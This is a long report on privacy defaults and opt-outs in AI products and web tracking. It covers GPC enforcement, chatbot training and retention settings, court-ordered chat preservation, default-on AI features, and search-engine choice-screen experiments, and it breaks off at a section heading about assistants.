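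The audit does not prove that 55 per cent of sites broke the law. Aziz and Wilson explain that the CCPA does not restrict setting cookies, and that a company may keep receiving data if it acts only as a service provider. The contracts that would show whether it does are private. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that the auditor also has an interest in finding violations, since it markets its tool to litigators. The academic studies do not have this conflict of interest, and they also found that a large share of opt-outs fail.

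#### Fines, and the duty on browsers

California has begun to penalise companies that ignore the signal. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* lists two more cases from early 2026: Disney settled for $2.75 million over opt-out failures on Disney+ and Hulu, and PlayOn Sports paid $1.1 million. Disney takes in more than $90 billion a year, so its penalty equals about 15 minutes of revenue. The order to change its systems probably matters more than the money. Hausladen and colleagues recommend concentrating on large publishers because these tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites, so one case can correct many sites.

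Cloud Four's *GPC opt out UX fails or malicious compliance* counts eleven states that require businesses to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC), and reports that since the start of 2026 websites may also have to confirm on screen that they have applied the opt-out. The confirmation lets people see whether the site detected their signal, but not whether the advertisers did.

Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox already support Global Privacy Control (GPC), but many people use browsers that have required them to install an extension for it. California will remove that obstacle from 2027 by requiring browsers to include the setting, though they won't have to turn it on.

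*Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 94 per cent of participants said they would turn GPC on, and 81 per cent understood what it does. But people who have just read an explanation of a privacy tool are likely to say they would use it, and many of them would never look for it in a menu. Apple's experience suggests a browser that asks each user once will record several times as many opt-outs as one that adds a switch to its settings.

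The signal's legal effect is limited to stopping a company from selling data or sharing it for targeted advertising. A chatbot provider that trains its own models on conversations does neither, so a user with GPC turned on still has to opt out of training separately.

Agents create another difficulty. A browser can attach the signal to every request it makes, but an agent that books a trip may pass the user's details to a second agent, which passes them to a hotel's system. In some of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, the preference travels with each of these messages. In one, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' sites. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed. A signal that covers only the companies further down the chain therefore leaves out the AI provider, which knows the most about the user.

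### Two lessons from website owners

Website owners can also opt out of AI training, usually by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect. They have run into two problems that can also affect consumer opt-outs.

An opt-out may reflect a default setting rather than a website owner's decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites, checked in October 2026. Depending on the country's web domain, 0.7 to 3.8 per cent of sites had opted out, and defaults chosen by website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15 to 78 per cent of these opt-outs. That share was highest in the Czech Republic, where one shop platform, Shoptet, had preselected "disallow" for AI training. Where a vendor turned the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites had it, compared with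 at most 2.1 per cent where owners had to turn it on themselves.

The law is unsettled on whether an opt-out that a platform sets by default counts as the site owner's own reservation of rights, so an AI company could try to dismiss these opt-outs the way advertisers dismissed Do Not Track. But the same objection applies to a site whose platform writes no opt-out, which stays open to AI companies without its owner having decided anything. An auditor should record who set each preference, for both opt-outs and permissions. A platform that wants its customers' opt-outs to withstand the objection should ask customers to choose when they sign up.

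An opt-out can also be easy to find but too damaging to use. In June 2026 Britain's CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer search queries with generated text. Howell (2026) explains in *Google Opt-Outs* that publishers can opt out for individual pages and remain in ordinary search results, and that Google may not rank them lower for doing so. They can also stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its models. Howell says the main duties start in December 2026, whereas Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that Google has nine months to comply.

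Several publishers told Digiday that they would hardly dare to opt out of Google's AI answers. Google includes them by default and does not show how many clicks the answers send them, so they cannot estimate how many they would lose by opting out. A publisher that opts out on its own may also gain little, because Google can write the answer from its competitors' articles. One former media executive feared that Google would then cite the low uptake as proof that publishers were satisfied. Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, argue that the remedy does not address the main harm, which is that Google keeps readers on its own pages.

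The argument for the order is that it gives publishers bargaining power. A publisher that can refuse AI Overviews without disappearing from search can withhold its content from them while it negotiates payment. It can also opt out a few pages and measure what happens to their traffic, which puts much less traffic at risk than withdrawing a whole site. The CMA says it will monitor the results and take further measures if necessary. Howell supports the bargaining argument but objects that readers will not know which sources are missing from an AI summary.

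Both sides could be right about different publishers. A subscription newspaper can risk experimenting, while a site that depends on advertising may not survive a fall in visits. The order would be more useful if Google had to report clicks from AI answers separately. For consumers too, if opting out of training removes a chatbot's memory or history, the number who opt out will understate the number who object.

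### A test an auditor can run

An outsider can check much of this without the company's help. They need new accounts or clean browser profiles, some of which stay opted in for comparison.

1. Record the setting's original state, then opt out. Note the time and take a screenshot.
2. Sign in on a second device and check that it shows the same value.
3. Use the product while recording the data that the app or browser sends, and compare it with the accounts that stayed opted in.
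4. Update the app and check the setting again. Do the same after signing out, reinstalling, changing to another plan and letting a subscription lapse.
5. Repeat the checks some weeks later, and whenever the company changes its terms or adds a major feature.

For a website, the recorded traffic shows whether the browser sent the signal, whether the site's string changed to an opt-out, and whether requests to advertisers contain that string. Aziz and Wilson visited inner pages as well as home pages and scrolled to the bottom of each, because some trackers load only then. An auditor should also visit each site twice without opting out, a control their study lacked, to measure how much the traffic varies by itself.

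Chatbots are harder to test. An app's network traffic can show whether it sends data to other companies and which value it stores for a setting, but technical names can be misleading. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster examined a cookie field called "isOptedOut" and concluded that it seemed to control whether the browser remembered account details and had no visible connection to training. An auditor who relied on that field could wrongly report a violation.

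Finding a rare fault requires testing many accounts. If the setting resets on none of 30 accounts after an update, the true reset rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A test needs about 300 accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one account in a hundred. The accounts should also cover different countries and plans, since the reports about ChatGPT differed between regions and some involved a change of subscription.

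No outside test can show whether a company kept a conversation out of training, because training happens on the company's own servers. Planting a unique phrase in a chat and later asking a new model about it is a weak check, since a model may train on a phrase once and never repeat it. The auditor needs company records that show the history of the setting for each test account and confirm that the system that assembles training data excluded those accounts' conversations. A regulator can demand these records, and a business customer can require them in its contract.

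## Setting the defaults for chat data: training, memory, retention and human review

OpenAI describes its practices in enough detail to follow one message through ChatGPT, although users can't see what happens on the company's servers. Suppose someone with a free personal account writes that they have stopped taking their antidepressants and asks how to keep this from their employer.

People share such things partly because chatbots make them feel understood. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it cared about them as a person would, but they still shared more sensitive information because it seemed to understand their situation. Since the study included only people who had felt this empathy, it doesn't show how common the effect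 is. The interviews suggest that reminding users they are talking to a machine may not make them more careful.

### A message sent with the default settings

ChatGPT saves a chat to the user's account until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. Deleting the chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately, such as a photo of a prescription.

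ChatGPT may also remember the antidepressants in later conversations. King and colleagues found that this memory feature was on by default in 2025, and that ChatGPT could use memories when it sent queries to outside search companies. Memory can be useful, since a later answer about painkillers could take the antidepressants into account. It could also embarrass the user if the subject came up while a colleague was looking at the screen.

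The training switch is on, so OpenAI may train its models on the message and the reply. The company says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, so some may remain.

People may also read the message. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users and fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors help improve the models. They read real prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, and summarise what the user wants. They then rate and criticise several possible replies.

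The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through a model meant to remove personal information, though the company acknowledges that the model misses some. The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's memories, which can include where the person lives, so the memory setting can affect how easily they could identify the user. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests that they did not expect a human to read it.

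Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users about this practice, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out. OpenAI's current help page discloses the practice. On that page, OpenAI also advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review, but someone who needs help with a medical problem can hardly follow that advice.

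### The same message with every opt-out used

A careful user could turn off training and memory, then write in a temporary chat, which stays out of the chat history and creates no memories. They would also have to choose an unpersonalised chat, because a personalised one can still draw on existing memories. They would avoid the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons too, since feedback can override a training opt-out.

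| What happens to the message | Default settings | Every opt-out used |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Use in later chats | Yes, through memory | No, apart from limited safety features |
| Model training | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Human review to improve models | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Human review for abuse, support or legal matters | Allowed | Allowed |
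| Longer storage for security or legal reasons | Possible | Possible |

Turning off the training switch achieves the most for the least effort, because it stops both training on the user's chats and human review for model improvement, while keeping chat history and memory. But the switch's name, "Improve the model for everyone", doesn't mention human review. Someone who doesn't mind a computer learning from their chats, but would mind a contractor reading them, could easily leave it on by mistake.

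These controls have several exceptions. OpenAI may use limited context from a person's chats in rare, high-risk situations even if memory is off, so that ChatGPT can respond more safely. It may also train on personal accounts' content during sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat under the account's usual settings and is available for training if the training switch is on. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* adds that a temporary chat can send data to another company if the user opens a custom version of ChatGPT that connects to outside services. None of these controls undoes training that has already taken place.

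### How six chatbots compare

The table shows the main defaults for personal and business accounts. The ChatGPT entry reflects OpenAI's current policies. The other entries come from King and colleagues, who read policies from May 2025 and took account of Anthropic's later change, and from *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models. The companies may have changed these settings since, so they are worth checking again before choosing a product.

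| Chatbot | As of | Training on personal accounts | Storage of personal chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Late 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Training off; chats stay until deleted unless the organisation sets a limit |
| Claude | September 2025 | On, with an opt-out | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Training off |
| Gemini | 2025 | On for adults, with an opt-out | 18 months by default; three years for chats that people have reviewed | Typically no training |
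| Copilot | May 2025 | On, with an opt-out | Limited, but period unclear | Typically no training |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | On, with no clear opt-out | As long as Meta considers necessary | Not described |
| Grok | Autumn 2025 | On, with an opt-out in X's settings | Not described | Not described |

The business entries for Gemini and Copilot are based on King and colleagues' general finding that developers typically exclude business data from training. The researchers criticise this as a two-tier system in which organisations get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it and may not be able to get it.

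A business account is not more private in every way, however. By default, ChatGPT's business plans save chats until the user deletes them, and the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a different retention period of at least 90 days. The organisation can also set its own rules on access to chats. Someone hiding a medical matter from their employer would be safer with a personal account and training turned off.

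Google's opt-out is harder to assess. King and colleagues write that Google gives users no clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists an opt-out for Google. Mireshghallah and Li say it is in Google's activity controls, among the settings for dozens of other services. Both descriptions could be fair if the control exists but is hard to find.

Opting out also matters more with some companies than with others, because they train on different data. In 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and said it removed names, phone numbers and email addresses from chats first. It was the only one of the six developers whose policies described removing such details from chats. But it also trained on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private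 messages, so its training data could include material from users who had never opened the chatbot.

Memory was on by default in both Copilot and ChatGPT, and Google and Meta also offered personalisation. The companies did not always explain in their policies whether they trained models on information stored in chatbot memory or shared it with their other products.

### Anthropic's change, and the case for training on chats

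When Anthropic began training on Claude users' chats by default in 2025, it also started keeping them longer. Users had until 28 September to opt out. If they did nothing, Anthropic could train on their conversations and coding sessions and would keep the data for five years. It still kept the data of users who opted out for 30 days. The changes did not affect business customers.

This combines the decision about training with the decision about retention. A user might be happy to help improve Claude but not want their conversations kept for five years, and they can avoid that only by refusing training. A company could instead offer a separate retention setting, as Google does by letting Gemini users choose three, 18 or 36 months.

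Even the 30-day limit had exceptions. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic could keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems flagged them, the systems' scores for up to seven years, and chats for up to ten years if the user had given feedback on them. Keeping flagged chats can help a company recognise repeated abuse. The reason for keeping a chat for ten years after a thumbs up is less clear, and few people who press the button would expect it.

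OpenAI says it trains on chats because real conversations make its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' problems. EFF agrees that AI tools generally improve as they train on more information, but argues that people should always be able to opt out. The documents Cox saw describe reviewers teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Those improvements help everyone, including people who have opted out.

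That is a good reason to collect some conversations, but a weaker reason to collect them by default. If only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users agreed to share theirs, OpenAI would still have conversations from millions of people. A better argument for the default is that volunteers may be unrepresentative. People with embarrassing or serious problems might be the least willing to share, so the models could improve least at helping them. Requiring everyone to choose would probably bring in a broader group than an opt-in hidden in the settings.

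King and colleagues object that providers train on chats by default without users' affirmative consent, which matters most when chats contain sensitive information. Mireshghallah and Li call the providers' opt-outs "deliberately complex". Their examples show real obstacles but do not establish that the complexity is deliberate. The description also fits some products much better than others. ChatGPT's switch, for example, takes seconds to use once a person knows about it.

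### How chats have reached other people

The documented cases involve sharing features, human reviewers, lawsuits and stolen passwords. A training opt-out would have prevented few of them.

Sharing features have made private chats public. More than 370,000 Grok chats became accessible through public links, according to Mireshghallah and Li. OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, then removed the feature after a public backlash, according to King and colleagues. Amazon also made shared chats from its Nova chatbot available to search engines, though without the user's name. Someone who sends a link to a friend has agreed only to let that friend read the chat. The safer default is to keep shared links out of search results and let the user revoke them.

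Human review has also exposed people's identities. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and King and colleagues note that the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Cox's report on ChatGPT documents access to sensitive chats but does not report that a reviewer identified or harmed anyone.

After that report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's defence will probably depend partly on whether its notices were clear enough. In Europe, a company would still have to inform people even if it removed usernames. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the duty to inform applies when the company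 collects the data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify anyone.

#### The New York Times case

A copyright lawsuit showed that a court can override a user's settings. The New York Times and other plaintiffs asked for evidence of what ChatGPT had written, and a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. From mid-May 2025, the company kept even deleted and temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*. A user who chose every opt-out that summer would still have had their messages stored well beyond 30 days.

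The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers using the API. It excluded Enterprise and Edu customers, and developers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and the order did not lead it to train on that data.

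OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The following month, it said it would retain a limited set of data from April to September because the Times was still demanding it. That set excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Deletion works normally again for new chats, but another such order is possible.

On 5 January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified chat logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The judge found that the magistrate judge who issued the orders had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

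In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider facing a lawsuit can come under conflicting pressures, because users want it to delete their chats promptly while its opponents in court may see deletion as destroying evidence. The best protection is not to store the data at all, which some business customers pay for.

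#### Stolen logins

Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins have appeared for sale on criminal markets. Criminals also steal passwords from people's own computers, so these sales don't show that OpenAI was breached. A stranger with a working login can read the account's entire saved history, even if the user has turned off training. Deleting old chats limits what the stranger finds, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, makes it harder to get in.

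### Harms that are possible but less well documented

A language model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them for someone else. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models memorise emotional disclosures at higher rates. Models are generally more likely to memorise text that appears many times in training, so the risk from a single chat is probably small. But memorisation is hard to reverse, because a company can't simply delete one conversation from a trained model.

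Mireshghallah and Li think researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 that they examined, 92 per cent dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. The incidents above support their view that other routes deserve more attention, but don't prove that memorisation is harmless, since a person whose words turn up in someone else's chat may never find out.

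Someone could also break into a provider's servers, and the damage would depend heavily on how long the provider keeps chats. If a person uses a chatbot at a steady rate and deletes nothing, a company that keeps chats for five years will eventually hold about 60 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. This is a strong argument for a short default, even for users who are content to have a model train on their conversations.

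Removing names from chats may not protect the people who wrote them. Kwesi and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even when the writers had tried to anonymise it. A message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer could identify someone without containing their name. The same risk applies to chats given to reviewers and to the logs in the New York Times case, though that does not mean anyone has identified a person from those logs.

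### Why a training opt-out reassures people less than a delete button

Kwesi and colleagues tested how privacy controls affect people who use chatbots for emotional support. They examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine kinds of control, then recruited 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined discussing anxiety, depression or a relationship problem with a new chatbot. They then rated four of the nine controls, one at a time, on how each would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel, using a seven-point scale.

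The table compares ratings of six controls with ratings of a button for deleting individual conversations. Each odds ratio is the odds of a higher rating for the control divided by the same odds for the delete button. A ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control lower than the delete button.

| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
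| Chat without saving to history | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Multifactor authentication | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process chats only on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

If a participant has a 50 per cent chance of saying that the delete button would make them more willing to use the chatbot, a ratio of 0.31 means they have about a 24 per cent chance of saying the same of a training opt-out. On the same assumption, the chance of saying that the opt-out would make them feel protected is about 20 per cent, the lowest of all nine controls.

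The analysis compares the other controls with the delete button, not with a chatbot that has no controls, so these results do not show that adding a training opt-out drives people away. An opt-out could make people more willing to use a chatbot, but much less so than a delete button.

The participants' written answers suggest several reasons for the low ratings. Many did not understand how training works. One was unsure whether their information would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Among those who did, 24 objected to giving a company valuable data for nothing, and they took the switch as confirmation that their distress had commercial value. Others began to worry only when the opt-out revealed that the company might train on their conversations. Some also doubted that turning training off would work.

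Deletion is easier to understand than a training opt-out, and it addresses what many participants feared most, which was a partner, relative or friend picking up their phone and reading their chats. Deleting a conversation keeps it from a "snoopy spouse", as one participant put it, while opting out of training does not. The preference for deletion is therefore partly sensible, but it could mislead people who mainly worry about training, since deleting a chat months later may be too late to keep it out of a model.

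The survey also gives a rough estimate of how many people opt out. Of the participants who saw the training opt-out, 14 per cent said they had used one for emotional conversations, while 46 per cent of those who saw the delete button said they had used that. About 157 people saw each control, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the opt-out runs from about 9 to 20 per cent. The participants reported their own behaviour and had unusually sensitive chats, so the figure can't replace a count from a provider's records. A provider that published such a count should also say how many users had ever opened the page with the switch.

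The study's scenarios were hypothetical, and people in real distress may pay less attention to privacy controls. About one participant in six thought no control offered meaningful protection. Better wording would not convince all of them, but it could help those who were confused. Instead of "Improve the model for everyone", a switch could read "Let us train our models on your chats, and let our staff and contractors read some of them". Fewer people would probably leave it on. A provider that measures success by people's willingness to use the product therefore has a reason to keep the vague label. Regulators should not treat the unease caused by a clear label as a design fault.

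## Switching on AI features and presetting an assistant

People who use ChatGPT have chosen to open a chatbot, but many others come across AI because a company adds it to an email service, messaging app or operating system they already use. The company has to decide whether the new feature starts on or off. Phone and browser makers also have to decide whose assistant responds when someone presses a button or says a wake word.

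### Four features and what became of their defaults

Google's default for AI in Gmail depends on the country. *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the "smart features", which include summaries and drafted replies, are on by default in the United States and off by default in Europe, the UK, Japan and Switzerland. Jackson, an American lawyer, attributes the difference to privacy laws that push companies to ask first.

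To turn the features off, a user has to change four settings on two devices. On a computer, the user unchecks "Smart features" in Gmail's settings, then opens a second menu and turns off two more switches. Some changes made on a computer don't reach the phone app, so the user also has to clear a box there. According to Jackson, some people have seen the features come back on after an update. People who opt out only because they object to the new summaries also lose Smart Compose, a sentence-completion tool that is years older than Gemini, Google's current AI model.

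Senders cannot control whether these features process their emails. If a patient writes to a doctor who has left the features on, Google's AI may summarise the message and draft the doctor's reply, whatever settings the patient has chosen in their own account. "Surveillance" is a strong word for this, since Google already stored the message and scanned it for spam. Google also says it does not broadly use private Gmail content to train its foundation models without additional safeguards, according to *AI Personalization Push*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software.

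Microsoft reversed the default setting for Recall before releasing it. Recall, announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot of a Windows computer every few seconds so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new line of laptops. Security researchers then showed that malicious software could read the stored text. In June, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during set-up, and that the company would encrypt the archive and add a face or fingerprint login. Recall reached the general public in April 2025.

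Even though Recall is off by default, a person who turns it on affects everyone who appears on their screen. The messaging app Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, so that Recall could not keep messages that were supposed to disappear.

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI assistant. People could use photos from public Instagram accounts as a reference for new images, and Meta included every public account automatically, Veiga reports in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). Anyone who objected had to opt out. Instructions for doing so spread on social media, and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Meta withdrew the photo-reference feature after three days but kept the image generator, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following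 Backlash* (2026).

Meta said it intended "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced". But the people whose photos it offered gained nothing from the feature and bore the risk of fake pictures. Opting out later would not have removed images that strangers had already made. An opt-in would have suited artists who like others to rework their pictures. Meta instead ended the feature for everyone, perhaps because the feature would have been much less attractive with only a few willing accounts.

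The Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp has lasted longer. Captain Compliance describes it as a chatbot with no simple "off" switch. WhatsApp told the BBC in April 2025 that the assistant was "entirely optional", meaning that nobody has to use it. An unused assistant does little harm, but an off switch is a modest request, and most of the comparable products that Kochar and colleagues audited have one.

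| Feature | Default | How people found out | Turning it off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail | On in the US; off in Europe, the UK, Japan and Switzerland | Many noticed summaries in their inbox | Four switches on two devices | Still on in the US in October 2026 |
| Recall in Windows | On, as first planned | Microsoft's announcement, weeks before the planned release | Possible in settings | Off by default before release |
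| Instagram photos in Muse Image | On for all public accounts | Posts by other users and a union | A setting in Instagram | Withdrawn after three days |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | On | The assistant appeared in the app | No full off switch | Still in the app in early 2026 |

Public anger helped to change two of these defaults, whose harms were easy to describe. One could let a thief read everything you had looked at, and the other could let a stranger make pictures of you. Email summaries are less alarming, so they are less likely to provoke an outcry even if many people would rather not have them. A company that waits for complaints will therefore correct the defaults that frighten people most and keep those that people only dislike.

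A better rule would let a feature be on by default if it does nothing until the user asks for it and a single switch removes it. If a feature reads or records things unprompted, especially things that belong to other people, it should be off by default, or the company should ask the user first. Under this rule, Recall and the Instagram feature should have been off by default, and the WhatsApp assistant could be on if Meta added a switch to remove it. Gmail's summaries are the hardest case because they involve reading private mail unprompted, but many people find them useful and the harm to most is slight. Since users differ and the mail is sensitive, Google should ask them whether they want the summaries.

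### Copilot in Microsoft 365

A default can also determine what people pay. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. The Personal plan's yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan's from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers with automatic renewal would get Copilot and pay the higher price from their next renewal unless they acted.

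The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers, in two emails and a blog post, that they had to accept Copilot at the new price or cancel. They could also have switched to a "Classic" plan, which offered their existing features without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers could find this plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

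This hid the Classic plan from the people most likely to want it, those who needed Word but not an AI assistant. Because they wanted to keep Word, they had no reason to start cancelling. Microsoft added a switch for disabling Copilot in January 2025, but using it did not lower the price.

If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for a year at the new prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more than on the Classic plans. The actual loss must be smaller, because some customers cancelled or found the Classic plan, and others were glad to have Copilot. The sum still matters because the maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum can instead go up to 30 per cent of the company's turnover during the breach.

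In November 2025 Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to a Classic plan by the end of the year, according to the Australian law firm Maddocks (2025). The ACCC replied that this was not a settlement and continued its case.

Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) analyses the defence Microsoft has since filed. Microsoft admits that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, so adding Copilot did not require separate consent. It also points out that the emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that another blog post in January 2025 did mention the Classic plans.

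Its most interesting argument is that the Classic plan was a "retention offer", a concession for customers who were about to leave. Companies often don't advertise such offers, and this plan would receive no new AI features and would eventually end. But a retention offer normally gives departing customers something better than they had. The Classic plan let them keep what they had at the same price, so to a subscriber it would have looked like a way to change nothing. Maddocks also expects the defence to struggle, because an ordinary reader of the emails would have concluded there were only two choices.

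The court had not ruled by late July 2026. Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to the same practice. Britain's CMA is investigating whether Microsoft misled customers there (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint (Gelling, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*, 2025).

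Whatever the court decides, a company that adds AI to a subscription can avoid the dispute by listing every available plan, including the one without AI, in the message that announces the change. An auditor should start cancelling a test subscription and read every page up to the final confirmation. Australian consumers discovered the Classic plan this way, and their reports alerted the ACCC.

### What use of a preset feature shows

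After the change, a great many Australians subscribed to a plan with Copilot, but this doesn't show that they wanted it. Similarly, the low use of Google's "web" filter, which shows traditional search results without AI Overviews, is weak evidence of how many people would turn AI Overviews off permanently if they could, because they have to select the filter again for each search. According to Captain Compliance, Google acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of searches use it.

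The best figures on use before and after a change of default come from search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96 per cent used Google for most searches. The researchers offered one group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and then left them alone. Of the Google users in this group, 81 per cent accepted.

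Among those who accepted, Bing's share fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. In the exit survey, only 38 per cent of those who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. From Bing's share alone, Microsoft could have wrongly concluded that nearly half of Google's users preferred Bing once they had it.

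These people had recently changed the setting with the researchers' help, so they knew they could change it back. Every search also reminded them of the default. People who have never opened an AI feature's settings, or who can't see it working, would probably be even less likely to turn off something they didn't want.

Usage counts are particularly misleading for features that run automatically. The number of email summaries Gmail displays depends mainly on how many accounts have the feature on. To find out whether people value the summaries, a company could run a randomised test of both defaults, or send a plain reminder to users who have them on by default and see how many turn them off.

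### Presets and choice screens for search engines

The same experiment tested a choice screen, which makes the user pick a service from a list. Regulators often propose choice screens as a remedy for preset services. Allcott and colleagues asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users chose Bing.

The result was very different when people had tried Bing first. The researchers paid another group to use it for two weeks, then asked them to choose a search engine without further payment. When offered $10, 58 per cent of Google users switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing afterwards. Two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

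Each result in the table is a share of all Google users in the group, including those who turned down the money. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the researchers did | Google users on Bing afterwards |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose | 1.2% |
| Paid them $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | About 19% |
| Paid them $10 to switch for two days, then left them alone | About 37% after two months |

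Experience with Bing explains the gap between the first two rows. Most Google users had never used Bing enough to know what it was like, and a choice screen did not change that. The higher figure in the last row includes people who would have gone back to Google if asked.

Allcott and colleagues then built an economic model to predict the effect of different rules. In the model, people leave a default only if they are paying attention and think the alternative is enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of switching. They estimated that this trouble was negligible but that 34 per cent of people were persistently inattentive.

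| Rule | Predicted effect on market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when Chrome is first installed | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points | Modest gain |
| Bing as the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the default, with a choice screen some time later | Google loses 15 points | Almost no change |

The delayed choice screen works best in the model because people try the less familiar service and then have an easy chance to leave it. Nobody has tried this on a whole market, and the dollar figure depends heavily on the model. The researchers studied only desktop computers, and they warn that switching may be harder on phones. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. Microsoft supplied some of the data.

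Evidence from Europe supports the finding that an immediate choice screen changes little. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found the EU's choice screen had only small effects on search. PPC Land's *EU forces 90 dominant Google to share its search data* (2026) reports a University of Antwerp analysis that found EU competition rules had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser but left Google with around 90 per cent of searches.

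### What this suggests for assistants
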